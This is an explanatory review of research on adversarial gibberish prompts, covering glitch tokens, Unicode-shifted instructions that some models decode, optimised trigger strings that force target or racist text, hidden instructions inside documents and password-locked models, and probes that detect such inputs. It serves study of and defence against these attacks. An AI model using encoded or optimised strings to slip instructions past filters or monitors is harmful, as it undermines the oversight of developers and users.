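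A single file can create such a token. StarCoder2, an open model for writing code, has several long tokens made of run-together pseudo-Latin. Land and Bartolo traced them to one document that demonstrated how long a variable name can be in Java.

Glitch tokens are unlikely to explain much of what searched strings do on Pythia and Llama 2, the two families on which researchers found many of those strings. Both families have few confirmed glitch tokens. A random string of 20 tokens from Llama 2's vocabulary would contain one of its 20 confirmed glitch tokens only about 1% of the time, though a search could favour them and the count leaves out milder cases.

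Land and Bartolo could not inspect the embeddings of commercial models, so they asked the models to repeat suspicious strings. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed to repeat many of them. GPT-4o's new tokenizer had new problem tokens, some apparently from Chinese advertisements. Suspicious tokens from Claude 2's tokenizer caused trouble in Claude 2.1 but not in Claude 3, which apparently uses a different tokenizer.

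### Glitch tokens in 2026

The newest counts look much higher. In *GlitchPatch* (2026), Tang, Qi and colleagues tested ten open models and labelled between 12% and 20% of each vocabulary as glitch tokens. They counted 29,451 among the 248,320 tokens of Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model.

Most of the increase comes from a broader definition. Tang and colleagues asked each model to repeat every token, spell it and count its characters, and they counted a token as a glitch if the model failed any of these tasks. Failures to repeat a token account for 16,884 of Qwen's total, or 7% of its vocabulary. Even the repetition test classifies tokens as glitches much more readily than the earlier test, because it checks only one reply and requires an exact copy. For example, a model that turned "bsite" into "website" would fail.

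The number of glitch tokens found in older models depends heavily on the definition used. Land and Bartolo confirmed 53 under-trained tokens in Mistral 7B, whereas Tang and colleagues found 3,058 tokens that a slightly earlier version of the same model could not repeat. The higher figures therefore do not show that glitch tokens have become more common.

Some of these failures also have little to do with missing training. The 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 share a tokenizer, but the larger one had 28% fewer glitch tokens under the broad definition and only 14% fewer when repetition was the sole test. Larger models tend to be better at spelling and counting letters, whatever the token.

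Tang and colleagues also tried to repair the glitch tokens without changing the models. They tested several ways to split each one into other tokens that spell exactly the same text, and chose the best. This fixed 85% of the glitch tokens on average, so most of the failures depended on how the text was divided. In one example, a model described "fortawesome" as a game about building forts. With a space after "fort", the model correctly described a library of icons.

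Undoing the last merge of each token fixed far fewer, 38% to 44% on the three models tested this way. Evidently, a token's parts are not always a good substitute for the token itself.

There is less evidence about the leading commercial models. Tang and colleagues write that the problem persists in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but they cite a bug report and two forum posts rather than systematic tests.

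### Unreadable instructions that large models can decode

A string can also look like noise because it contains an ordinary instruction in an unfamiliar encoding. In *À la recherche du sens perdu*, Erziev (2025) tested whether models could read such strings without learning the code first.

Unicode, the international standard for text, gives every character a number, such as 97 for "a". Erziev took the instruction "say abracadabra" and added the same multiple of 256 to every character's number. Adding 118,784, for instance, turns the letters into Byzantine musical symbols. Erziev made 4,342 versions of the instruction this way, using almost every multiple that gives valid text.

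Erziev sent these to 14 models, on their own and with the English word "decipher" in front. A reply counted as a success if it contained a word within three single-letter changes of "abracadabra". Some models received only part of the set because of cost and usage limits.

| Model | Versions tested | Decoded without "decipher" | Decoded with "decipher" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4,342 | 301 | 1,299 |
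| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4,342 | 90 | 449 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 4,342 | 24 | 41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,445 | 9 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 1,416 | 14 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 4,342 | 0 | 0 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet decoded 7% of the versions without the hint and 30% with it. Erziev notes that different models could read quite different encodings. But there was a lot of overlap within the Claude family. Claude 3.7 Sonnet decoded 65 of the 90 versions that Claude 3.5 Haiku decoded without the hint, far more than the about six expected by chance.

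Using "abracadabra" probably made the task easier. The encoding always replaces a given letter with the same symbol, which preserves the word's unusual pattern of repeated letters, so a model might guess the word from the pattern alone. But Erziev also got relevant replies to longer encoded instructions, so guessing cannot be the whole explanation.

The paper's explanation is separate from these results, and Erziev calls it "pure speculation". It starts from the fact that many tokenizers work on bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 in which computers store text. In the musical encoding, "say" becomes these bytes:

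| Letter | Ordinary byte | Bytes in the musical encoding |
|---|---|---|
| s | 115 | 240, 157, 129, 179 |
| a | 97 | 240, 157, 129, 161 |
| y | 121 | 240, 157, 129, 185 |

The first three bytes are always the same, and the last is the ordinary byte plus 64. If the tokenizer gives each byte its own token, the model receives a simple substitution cipher with three filler tokens before each letter. Models can read text such as "a!b!r!a!", so perhaps they skip the fillers here too and then work out the shift.

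Nobody has confirmed this by looking inside a model, and the strongest performers in the test are closed models. Erziev accepts that tokenization alone does not seem to explain the results. The other encodings that use four bytes per character have almost the same structure, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on about 70% of them even with the hint.

### Did DALL-E 2 have a secret vocabulary?

Encoded instructions have a definite meaning that anyone with the right table can recover. In 2022, researchers disagreed about whether the same was true of nonsense words that affected DALL-E 2, OpenAI's system for generating pictures from text.

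DALL-E 2 usually drew gibberish when asked for a picture containing text. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) used this gibberish as prompts. They asked for two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles, and copied the words from the picture. "Vicootes" produced pictures of vegetables, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. A longer phrase, "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", seemed to mean bugs or pests. When they joined the bird phrase to the bug phrase with the word "eating", some of the pictures showed birds eating bugs.

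They concluded that DALL-E 2 seemed to have developed a vocabulary of its own, but also reported that it was unstable. The bug phrase produced bugs or pests in only about half of the pictures. The bird phrase sometimes produced flying insects when they asked for a different artistic style. Many other strings gave unrelated pictures. The published examples are the ones that worked, and they were found by hand through a lot of trial and error.

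Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, offered a less mysterious explanation. DALL-E 2's tokenizer splits "Apoploe vesrreaitais" into pieces, some of which also begin "Apodidae" and "Ploceidae", the scientific names of two bird families. Part of the string's effect may therefore come from its overlap with real words.

Millière built new words from fragments of real ones to show that fragments can have this effect. "Uccoisegeljaros", which combines parts of the Italian, French, German and Spanish words for birds, made DALL-E 2 draw birds. "Voiscellpajaraux" worked too, although its parts do not match the tokenizer's divisions, so shared tokens cannot be the only cause. A general resemblance to real names also mattered. Invented Latin names produced pictures of organisms, and "Woldenbüchel" produced German-looking villages.

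This may also explain the bug phrase's failures. According to Daras and Dimakis, the pictures without bugs mostly showed other animals. One would expect this if DALL-E 2 treated the phrase as a vaguely scientific name and not as a word for bugs. A fair test would have compared the phrase with other invented Latin-looking phrases, but neither paper reports doing this.

Millière's words did not have fixed meanings across systems either. "Farpapmaripterling", built from words for butterfly, produced butterflies in DALL-E 2 but mushrooms in DALL-E mini, a separate, less powerful system. "Maripofarterling", which rearranges much the same pieces, produced butterflies in both.

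Even real words did not have one stable role in DALL-E 2. Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) found in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* that the model could draw both senses of an ambiguous noun in one picture, or apply one word to two different objects. So an occasional failure does not show that a nonsense word has no meaning for the model. But calling such words a "vocabulary" suggests more stability than the evidence supports, and associations with parts of real words explain the successes at least as well as a vocabulary would.

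Strings that look equally meaningless to a person can work for different reasons. "SolidGoldMagikarp" confuses a model because the model had little or no training on that token. Byzantine musical symbols can convey an instruction because some large models are unexpectedly good at decoding. A long search can also find a combination of ordinary tokens that happens to make a target sentence likely, even if each token contributes only a little. This can explain the Hennepin Avenue string, which does not encode its target sentence and works on Llama 2, a model with few under-trained tokens.

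## Does the geometry of the model's representations explain them?

Geometry helps explain why many different strings can lead to the same output, but it does not yet explain why one string works and a similar one fails. The best-known geometric account comes from a short 2023 study of GPT-2. Later results rule out the strongest form of that account, but a weaker form is still possible.

### The region hypothesis

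Texts with related meanings tend to have similar vectors inside a language model, so texts about climate change, for example, can loosely be said to occupy a region. Subhash and colleagues proposed that a trigger string acts like a single vector in the region of the text it was optimized to produce. On this account, the search looks for tokens whose vectors combine to reach that region. Many combinations could do that, but few would be readable. The ideal trigger would act like the vector that best represents every possible text of that kind.

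They had first suspected that models might give disproportionate attention to the trigger's tokens, but they found no conclusive evidence of this in DistilBERT, a small model they used to classify reviews as positive or negative.

The region hypothesis could also explain why longer triggers work better and why the output is fluent. Longer triggers might capture more of the target text's meaning, and the model might, in effect, receive a meaningful text instead of gibberish. The hypothesis explains less well why triggers transfer between models that tokenize text the same way, as Subhash and colleagues observed. Each model learns its own embeddings, so a string would have to reach the right region in each model's space separately.

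### The test on GPT-2

Subhash and colleagues tested the idea on the 117-million-parameter GPT-2, mainly with the string that Wallace and colleagues had found to trigger racist text. They compared ten groups of text:

- the string itself and three variants with a different last word
- the target sentences from the original search
- other racist sentences, which the search had not used
- seven groups of sentences written by ChatGPT: random English sentences, sentences about climate change, sentences about Donald Trump, and positive sentences about each of four racial or religious groups

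For each text, they averaged GPT-2's final-layer vectors over every token position, which gave one vector of 768 numbers. They then used UMAP, a method that arranges points in fewer dimensions so that nearest neighbours stay close together.

In a three-dimensional UMAP map, the triggers, the target sentences and the other racist sentences formed a tight cluster, and the positive sentences about the four groups formed another. The result held for a range of UMAP settings and for maps with up to 250 dimensions. On four measures of distance, the triggers were on average closest to the target sentences and the other racist sentences.

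This is some support for the hypothesis. The string was much closer to the racist sentences than to the positive ones. Its last word names a racial group, which might place it close to any text about that group, but the name alone does not explain this difference.

Subhash and colleagues then repeated the test with the flat-earth string "Historical theories earth sphericalitionally" and with an anti-vaccination string they had found. On average, both strings were closer to their target sentences than to most other groups of sentences. But the flat-earth string was also close to sentences that reject the flat-earth theory, and the anti-vaccination string was also close to sentences that support vaccination. GPT-2's output after these strings was similarly mixed.

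For these two strings, then, the region seems to correspond to a subject, not an opinion about it. That fits the results of Heidenreich and Williams, whose triggers controlled GPT-2's topic much better than its stance.

### Weaknesses of the test

The flat-earth string contains "earth" and "spherical", and the anti-vaccination string contains "Doctors", "vaccinated" and "Poison". Any text with these words might be near other texts on the same subject, whether or not it works as a trigger. The ten groups contained no failed triggers or random strings of tokens. The failed string "Earth theoristsrenheit relativitycean logic" would have been a useful comparison, because if it lay just as close to the flat-earth sentences, closeness could not explain why the other string succeeded.

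Averaging the final-layer vectors causes another problem. GPT-2 computes each next token from the final-layer vector at the last position only. Attention in each layer uses the vectors that entered that layer, so nothing uses the final layer's output at earlier positions. In a six-token string, five of the six averaged vectors therefore have no effect on the continuation. They may resemble earlier-layer vectors that do have an effect, but the test did not measure the earlier-layer vectors.

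The projection adds further uncertainty. UMAP preserves which points are neighbours better than it preserves the distances between far-apart points. Even the distances in 250 dimensions come from UMAP's maps, not from the original vectors. Subhash and colleagues also tried two other projection methods and chose UMAP because it gave the most useful picture, which makes it more likely that the pattern is due to chance. They warn that dimensionality reduction may give an incomplete picture.

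Even a perfect map would show only that triggers and target texts are close together, not that their closeness causes the output. A stronger test would be whether distance predicts success across many triggers. Heidenreich and Williams, for instance, scored 600 triggers, with success rates from 0% to 100% if failures are included. Researchers could also move a hidden state towards or away from the supposed region and see whether the topic of the output changes.

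### Strings for exact sentences form their own cluster

*Talking Nonsense* seems to suggest the opposite. Cherepanova and Zou compared Llama 2 7B's final-layer hidden states for successful trigger strings, random strings and ordinary "Repeat this sentence" prompts. They took the state at the last token of each prompt, which determines the first token of the reply. In a UMAP projection, the three kinds of prompt formed separate clusters. If a trigger string simply took the place of an ordinary prompt, one would expect the two to lie together.

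However, all the ordinary prompts begin with the same three words and end with the target sentence, so they would probably resemble each other whatever the sentence was about. The clusters show that Llama 2 represents the kinds of prompt differently, but not whether the Hennepin Avenue string is closer to the request for its own sentence than to requests for other sentences.

Some gap between the representations of trigger strings and random strings is almost inevitable. Given random tokens, these models typically reply that the question does not make sense, whereas a successful trigger string makes them produce the target immediately. The last hidden state determines how the reply begins, so these different replies require different states. *Talking Nonsense* nevertheless treats the gap as a sign that the trigger strings have some structure.

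The two studies do not strictly contradict each other. Subhash and colleagues used GPT-2 and compared the averaged vectors of topic triggers with those of their target texts. Cherepanova and Zou compared single vectors of fixed-text triggers with those of requests, in a much larger chat model. Probes in later studies also distinguished optimised strings from ordinary prompts, which is consistent with the separate clusters.

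A small example shows how states in different places can lead to the same token. With the output vectors u and the last hidden state h introduced earlier, token i wins under greedy decoding if

u(i) · h > u(j) · h, for every other token j

Suppose that hidden states had two coordinates and that there were only two tokens, "Hennepin" with the output vector (1, 0) and "Sorry" with (0, 1). "Hennepin" then wins whenever the first coordinate of h is larger than the second:

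| Hidden state | Score of "Hennepin" | Score of "Sorry" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 9) | 10 | 9 | "Hennepin" |
| (1, −8) | 1 | −8 | "Hennepin" |
| (9, 10) | 9 | 10 | "Sorry" |

The first two states give the same output even though they are about 19 units apart, while the first and third give different outputs at a distance of only 1.4 units. A trigger string therefore has to put the hidden state on the right side of certain boundaries, but the state does not have to be near the one that an ordinary prompt produces.

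At the last step, each output has a region by definition. Every string that makes the model begin with "Hennepin" produces a representation in the region where that token scores highest. The region hypothesis is informative only if it means more than this, for example that the earlier layers have a region for a whole subject and that the string works because it reaches that region.

### Can a trigger string and an ordinary prompt become the same point?

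If a gibberish string were literally the same as a meaningful text to the model, both would produce the same hidden state. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2026) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that this almost never happens. "Injective" means that different inputs always give different results. Their theorem applies to the final hidden state at the last token in the standard design of text-generating models.

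The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Take two different prompts, s and s′, and let D(θ) be the squared distance between their last hidden states when the model's parameters are θ.
2. D is a real-analytic function of θ, which is a very strong form of smoothness. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, much as a polynomial that is not constantly zero has only a few roots.
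3. D is not zero everywhere, because one can choose parameters by hand that make the last position attend almost entirely to the first token that differs between the prompts.
4. Developers set the initial parameters at random, and the chance of landing exactly on a set with no volume is zero. The number of prompts up to a given length is finite, so this holds for all pairs at once.
5. A step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of parameters, but it cannot squash a region with volume into a set without any. The result therefore still holds after training.

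The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in practice. They compared the last hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, on models from the GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Phi-4 families. They counted two states as identical if they were less than 0.000001 apart, and found no identical pairs. For Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last.

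There is plenty of room for different strings to produce different hidden states. Specifying a 20-token string from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens takes about 300 bits, whereas a hidden state of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits.

Nikolaou and colleagues also wrote a program that recovers a prompt from its hidden states at one layer. A hidden state depends only on the current token and the ones before it, so the program can try tokens for the first position until the state matches, then do the same for the second, and so on. On the smallest GPT-2, it recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, including 10 random sequences of tokens. The model evidently retains the original gibberish rather than replacing it with a cleaned-up sentence.

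Different points can still be close together or have the same effect. The theorem also applies to two ordinary prompts that differ by one comma. It rules out a trigger string and an ordinary prompt becoming the same point, but they could still share the features that matter for the output. In the two-coordinate example, (10, 9) and (1, −8) are distinct points that lead to the same token.

### Why many strings can serve the same purpose

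The number of possible strings is part of the explanation. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, as in Llama 2 and Vicuna, the number of 20-token strings is

32,000²⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁹⁰

The model could reply with any of 32,000¹⁵, or about 4 × 10⁶⁷, sequences of 15 tokens. If the 20-token strings were spread evenly over these replies, 32,000⁵ strings, or about 3 × 10²², would lead to each reply. Almost all of them would be gibberish, because almost all possible strings are gibberish.

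Strings are not spread evenly across possible replies, however. The search in *Talking Nonsense* almost never reached its random targets, though an even spread would give a random sequence of 15 tokens as many working strings as a sentence about Minneapolis. A shortage of strings explains the failures only for targets longer than the string, because the average number of strings per target is enormous for shorter ones. The other failures probably occur because most strings lead to a fairly small set of sensible replies, such as a complaint that the message is unclear, and few or none lead to any particular random sequence.

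The number of working strings also doesn't explain how a search finds one. If one string in 10⁶⁰ led to a certain sentence, about 10³⁰ strings would work, but testing 256,000 strings at random, as many as GCG tests in a full run, would almost certainly find none. GCG succeeds because it can improve step by step on strings that nearly work.

In tests on Pythia by Rakotonirina and colleagues, each token of a shortened string could be replaced with any of about 300 others, on average, and the model would still produce the same sentence. An eight-token string would therefore have about 2,400 working neighbours that differ from it in one token.

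Sensible sentences are easier targets than random sequences because their earlier tokens already make most of the later ones probable. To make the model print y₁, y₂, …, yₘ under greedy decoding, the string has to satisfy m conditions at once: y₁ must be the most probable first token, y₂ must be the most probable token after the string and y₁, and so on. Once Llama 2 has printed "Hennepin Avenue is a major street in", many different strings would leave "Minneapolis" as the most probable next token. In a random sequence, the earlier tokens don't help predict the next one, so every token depends on the string.

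### How much can a short string control?

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, studied this with control theory, the branch of engineering that asks how far an input can steer a system. They start from a given piece of text, x₀, and put a string u of at most k tokens in front of it. The reachable set Rᵏ(x₀) contains every output that some such string can make the model produce under greedy decoding. They call a model k-ε controllable on a collection of texts and target outputs if

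Pr( y is not in Rᵏ(x₀) ) ≤ ε

where the probability is over pairs of a text x₀ and a target y from the collection.

They tested Llama 7B, Falcon 7B and Falcon 40B on passages from Wikipedia, trying to make each model predict a single target token. With strings of up to 10 tokens, they succeeded at least 97% of the time when the target was the token that really came next in the passage, and at least 85% of the time when it was one of the 75 tokens that were already most likely. Strings of four tokens or fewer could make some of the least likely tokens the most likely.

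These rates are lower limits, because a failed search does not prove that no string exists. The real next token was often fairly probable to begin with, which makes the 97% less surprising. The result for the least likely tokens is more striking, but it is plausible because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 10¹⁸ four-token strings, and these only have to cover 32,000 possible next tokens.

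Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit on the outputs that added tokens can produce from a single attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer. The limit depends on the singular values of the head's matrices, which measure how much those matrices can stretch a vector, and it does not extend to a whole model.

Forcing a single token is much easier than forcing a sentence. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how control grows with the size of the input. Fort did not mainly search for tokens. The experiments changed the vectors that enter the first layer directly, as if one could type any point in the embedding space. For models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the longest output that Fort could dictate word for word grew in proportion to the number of positions changed:

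t_max = κ × a

Here a is the number of token positions whose vectors Fort controlled, t_max is the number of output tokens, and κ depends on the model. For the 70-million-parameter model, κ was about 24, so changing the vector at one position could determine about 24 output tokens.

Fort explains κ by counting bits. A vector with d coordinates of p bits each gives d × p bits of control, and choosing one output token from a vocabulary of size V takes log₂ V bits. If it takes χ bits of input to control one bit of output, then

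κ = (d × p) / (χ × log₂ V)

With d = 512, p = 16 and V = 50,000, one vector holds 8,192 bits and one output token costs about 15.6 bits. A κ of 24 therefore gives a χ of about 22. Across the models, χ stayed between about 16 and 25, although the largest model had more than 80 times as many parameters as the smallest. (Fort's paper gives the number of possible vectors in this example as 2²⁰⁴⁸, evidently a slip for 2⁸¹⁹².)

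Real tokens give far less control than freely chosen vectors. Choosing a token provides only 15.6 bits, and on the 70-million-parameter model it took about 8 input tokens to control one output token. Tokens therefore need about 8 bits of input per bit of output, while vectors need about 22. Fort describes the two as within a factor of two, though these rounded figures suggest nearly three. The model may not use all 16 bits of each number in a vector, which would narrow the gap. Either way, tokens give less control mainly because they carry less information.

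In *Talking Nonsense*, trigger strings of 20 tokens often controlled a sentence of 10 tokens or more, which seems to conflict with a ratio of eight to one. The difference probably arises because Fort's formula counts the full log₂ V bits for every output token, as if all tokens were equally likely. A token to which the model already assigns a high probability takes far fewer bits to control.

As a rough estimate, a 20-token string for Llama 2 carries about 300 bits, so at 8 bits of input per bit of output it could control about 37 bits of output. A random token takes 15 bits, so that is enough for two or three random tokens. It is enough for about nine tokens of a fluent sentence if each needs 4 bits (a perplexity of 16). Cherepanova and Zou found that targets of up to 10 tokens were much easier to elicit than long ones. But the 8-to-1 ratio comes from a much smaller model, so the agreement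 may be partly luck.

Fort also tested a single change to the vectors that had to produce different targets after n different texts. The length of each target then shrank in proportion:

t_max = κ × a / n

This may help explain why universal triggers control topics rather than specific sentences. A string that has to work whatever the user types next must spread its limited control over many possible inputs. Distance within the text mattered less. In the 70-million-parameter model, changing the first token's vector could still dictate about eight tokens that came after roughly 1,000 tokens of other text.

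Fort's results support a general account of adversarial inputs, in which models are easy to steer when the attacker controls many more dimensions than the output has. A small colour picture can consist of 3,072 numbers but have only ten possible labels, so it is likely to be close to a boundary with every other label. That fits the finding that changes too small to see can alter a picture's label. Trigger strings are not small changes to a sensible prompt, so the account is better at explaining how much control an attacker has than why the strings look like gibberish.

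### Regions inside a single layer

Another line of research divides a model's space into regions exactly, using the structure of its layers. Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2024), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation*, analysed the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer separately. (The feed-forward part is the multi-layer perceptron, M in the update rule given earlier.)

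An attention head gives each earlier position a weight. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the head's output is a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens. With three tokens, the output must lie inside the triangle that the three vectors form. A second head has its own triangle, and the sum of the two outputs can lie anywhere in a larger shape, such as a hexagon. The tokens of a trigger string therefore determine the set of possible attention outputs in that layer, and the attention weights select one of them.

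The feed-forward network then processes this point, added to the position's previous state. If the network uses a simple activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, it is piecewise affine:

M(x) = A(ω) x + b(ω), for every x in region ω

An affine map multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. The network divides its input space into regions with flat boundaries and applies a different affine map in each. For an example with one coordinate, take f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 × ReLU(x − 1):

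| Region | Formula in this region |
|---|---|
| x below 0 | 0 |
| x from 0 to 1 | x |
| x above 1 | 2 − x |

In a real layer, each unit adds a boundary, and each region corresponds to one combination of active and inactive units. The smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 of these units per layer, so a layer has at most 2³⁰⁷² regions. The actual number is smaller because many combinations can never occur.

Modern language models use smooth activation functions, which do not switch abruptly. Balestriero and colleagues treat this case probabilistically, with an input belonging to several regions to different degrees. The feed-forward layers of Llama 2 also multiply two functions of the same input, so the map can curve inside a region. For such models, "affine within each region" is better read as an approximation.

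The account would explain how a model can process two quite different strings in the same way. If their hidden states fall in the same region, the layer applies the same matrix to both. The account also makes precise the idea that a model can process some inputs by different rules from others.

This geometry would not explain why trigger strings break so easily. The map is continuous, so if changing a token pushes the state across a boundary, the crossing itself does not make the output jump. In the example, both formulas give 1 at the boundary x = 1, and only the slope changes. Under greedy decoding, the sudden change comes at the end, when a small change in the scores gives a different token the highest score.

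These regions also differ from the topic regions in the hypothesis, because there are far too many of them. Balestriero and colleagues point out that each token of a prompt will almost surely fall into a different region. A subject such as the shape of the earth would therefore have to correspond to a vast number of regions in every layer. The account is also not specific to gibberish, since the layers divide their space in the same way for all inputs.

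The regions carry information about a text's content, at least enough to make one broad distinction. Balestriero and colleagues described each text by seven numbers per layer, which summarise which units were active and how far the states were from the nearest boundaries. A simple classifier used the resulting 224 numbers for Llama 2 7B to tell toxic from non-toxic texts, with an area under the ROC curve of 99.2%, where 50% is chance. Like the clusters on GPT-2, this is a correlation, and the texts were ordinary language, not trigger strings.

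### What topological studies have tested

Two studies from 2026 report that adversarial inputs change the shape of a model's representations, but neither examined strings like the Hennepin Avenue one.

Both use persistent homology, a method for describing the shape of a set of points. It connects all points that are at most some distance ε apart and gradually increases ε. For example, if the points are the four corners of a square with sides of length 1, the sides connect at ε = 1 and form a loop around an empty middle. At ε ≈ 1.41, the diagonals connect too, triangles fill the middle, and the loop disappears. A loop that survives over a wide range of ε reflects a large hole in the data, whereas a short-lived one may be noise.

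Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, applied this to the last-token hidden states of six open models with 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters. They use "adversarial" for two situations, one in which a document the model has to read contains a hidden instruction, and another in which researchers have trained a model to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. The inputs in the first situation are ordinary tasks with another task inserted, so they work without a search for gibberish strings.

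For nearly all the models, the adversarial states were more spread out than the normal ones and formed fewer but longer-lasting loops. Fay and colleagues call this "topological compression". A classifier that used these features separated the two kinds of states perfectly. But it classified samples of 4,096 hidden states at a time, because a single point has no loops. The method could therefore compare a large collection of trigger strings with a large collection of ordinary prompts, but it could not show why a particular string works.

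Tsai, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Vulnerability*, also report topological compression, but use the term differently. They studied attention weights rather than hidden states, in small models such as BERT and DistilGPT2, with 20 samples per condition. They treated two tokens as close together when the attention weight between them was strong, then looked for loops among the tokens of a single input.

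Tsai and colleagues made their adversarial inputs by putting a readable English sentence, such as a warning that high performance might lead to compliance reviews, in front of ordinary prompts. Loops were shorter-lived in these inputs than in normal ones, whereas Fay and colleagues found longer-lived loops. The two studies measure different objects, so both results can be correct, but they do not confirm each other. Tsai and colleagues also give only illustrative model outputs, and several of their models, including BERT, are not designed to write text, so the measured changes do not show that an attack succeeded. The changes may come partly from the extra words, since a longer input divides each token's attention among more tokens.

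## How do the layers turn gibberish into fluent text?

In small open models, a twin prompt and its original remain distinguishable throughout the network, and their predictions become alike only in the last few layers. So the layers do not seem to begin by translating gibberish into an ordinary prompt. Researchers know much less about which parts of the network make the predictions alike.

When the smallest GPT-2 processes the flat-earth string "Historical theories earth sphericalitionally==", the state at the last position before the first layer contains only the embedding of "==" and information about its place in the text. Twelve layers later, the model has to predict a sensible next token from that state, using information that attention has brought in from tokens such as "earth" and "spherical".

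The text is fluent partly because the model writes one token at a time. At each step, the layers only have to produce a plausible next token, not turn six fragments into a whole paragraph. Once GPT-2 has written 50 tokens, the gibberish makes up only about a tenth of its input, and the rest is text it wrote itself. The first few tokens are harder to explain, and most of the internal measurements are of the state from which the model predicts the first one.

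### Reading a prediction before the last layer

A model normally turns a hidden state into token scores only after the last layer. But each layer adds to the state rather than replacing it, so researchers can apply the same conversion earlier. Melamed and colleagues did this in 2025, using a method they trace to a 2020 post by the blogger nostalgebraist on the "logit lens". In simplified notation:

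prediction after layer ℓ = softmax( U × N(h(t, ℓ)) )

N is the model's final normalisation step, which rescales the state, and U is the table of output vectors. The result is what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing.

Suppose again that states have two coordinates, which are the scores of "Hennepin" and "Sorry". Leaving out the normalisation, an original prompt and its twin might give these states:

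| Layer | State, original | State, twin | Probability of "Hennepin", original | Probability of "Hennepin", twin | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Middle | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | 88% | 27% | 0.83 |
| Last | (4, 0) | (4, 1) | 98% | 95% | 0.01 |

The two states differ in the early layer but lead to the same prediction, so a low divergence does not mean the states are the same.

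The projection can also miss information. Training shapes U and N to work on the states after the last layer. A middle layer might represent "a street in Minnesota" in a form that later layers still have to convert into scores for words, and the projected prediction would then not reflect it.

### Where the twin and the original diverge

Melamed and colleagues projected the last token's state after every layer of their 17 open models to get a prediction, then calculated the divergence between the predictions for each original and its twin. In all the models trained to follow instructions, the two predictions were close in the early layers, gradually moved apart in the middle layers and converged sharply in the last few. In the base models, the predictions tended to differ more from the start, but they also converged sharply near the end.

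The early similarity may simply come from how chat prompts are formatted. Developers usually put a chat model's prompt inside a template, which ends with a marker that opens the model's turn. If Melamed and colleagues used these templates, the original and the twin ended with the same token, and the states at that token would start out almost the same. In a base model without a template, the prompts often end differently. For example, one request to Pythia ended with a full stop, and its twin ended with "?).".

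Another of their results fits this explanation. The most influential token was most often punctuation in the base models, but not in the instruction-trained ones. This would be expected if the last token of an instruction-trained model's input came from the template rather than the prompt. If so, the early layers of instruction-trained models might have done little to make gibberish resemble English.

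The convergence at the end comes partly from how the researchers chose the prompts. They searched for prompts with similar final outputs and discarded poor matches, so a twin that failed to converge would usually not have been in the sample. The late timing of the convergence is more informative.

The match was also fairly loose, because the search stopped as soon as a twin's divergence over whole continuations fell to 5. With natural logarithms, a divergence of 5 means that a typical answer to the original prompt is about 150 times less probable after the twin than after the original.

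The divergence in the middle layers is evidence against the simplest version of the region hypothesis, in which the model in effect receives a meaningful text and continues it. If it did, we would expect the twin and the original to lead to similar predictions from some early layer onwards. The two prompts could still share information about the subject that the projection doesn't show. Subhash and colleagues suggested tracking distances from layer to layer as future work on topic triggers, but the 2025 measurements cover only twin prompts.

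### What the probes detect

Melamed and colleagues also trained probes to tell the twins from natural prompts. At each layer, they took the last token's state and ranked its coordinates by how much their averages differed between the two groups:

difference in coordinate j = average over natural prompts − average over twins

They then gave the highest-ranked coordinates to a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted inputs. It separated the two groups with high accuracy, even when it used only a few coordinates.

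For comparison, the researchers trained probes to tell one set of natural prompts from another, and natural prompts from randomly generated ones. Both kinds of probe did little better than guessing. The second result is surprising if "randomly generated" means random tokens, because Cherepanova and Zou found that Llama 2's last states for random strings formed a separate cluster, and a string of random tokens usually ends in a way no English sentence does. Until someone explains that result, it is hard to know how much we can learn about the twins from the comparison.

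The last token, which Rakotonirina and colleagues found to be especially important, complicates probing too. A probe that receives the state at this token could succeed partly by recognising unusual endings, at least in models without a template. We would then learn which token came last, but little about how the model processed the rest of the string.

### Why a detectable difference may not matter

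A model can represent two prompts differently without using the difference. Suppose that the last state has a third coordinate, which no output vector takes into account:

| Prompt | Score of "Hennepin" | Score of "Sorry" | Third coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Twin | 4 | 0 | −5 |

A probe could separate the prompts perfectly by checking the sign of the third coordinate, even though setting that coordinate to zero would leave both predictions unchanged. To find out whether a difference affects the output, researchers have to change the state and check whether the predictions change.

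Melamed and colleagues did this by setting the highest-ranked coordinates to zero, one layer at a time, and comparing the ten most probable next tokens. Removing these coordinates had a much larger effect than removing random ones, but in most layers the effect was about the same for the twins as for the original prompts. The researchers had expected a larger effect on the twins, because earlier studies had found optimised strings more sensitive to changes in their tokens.

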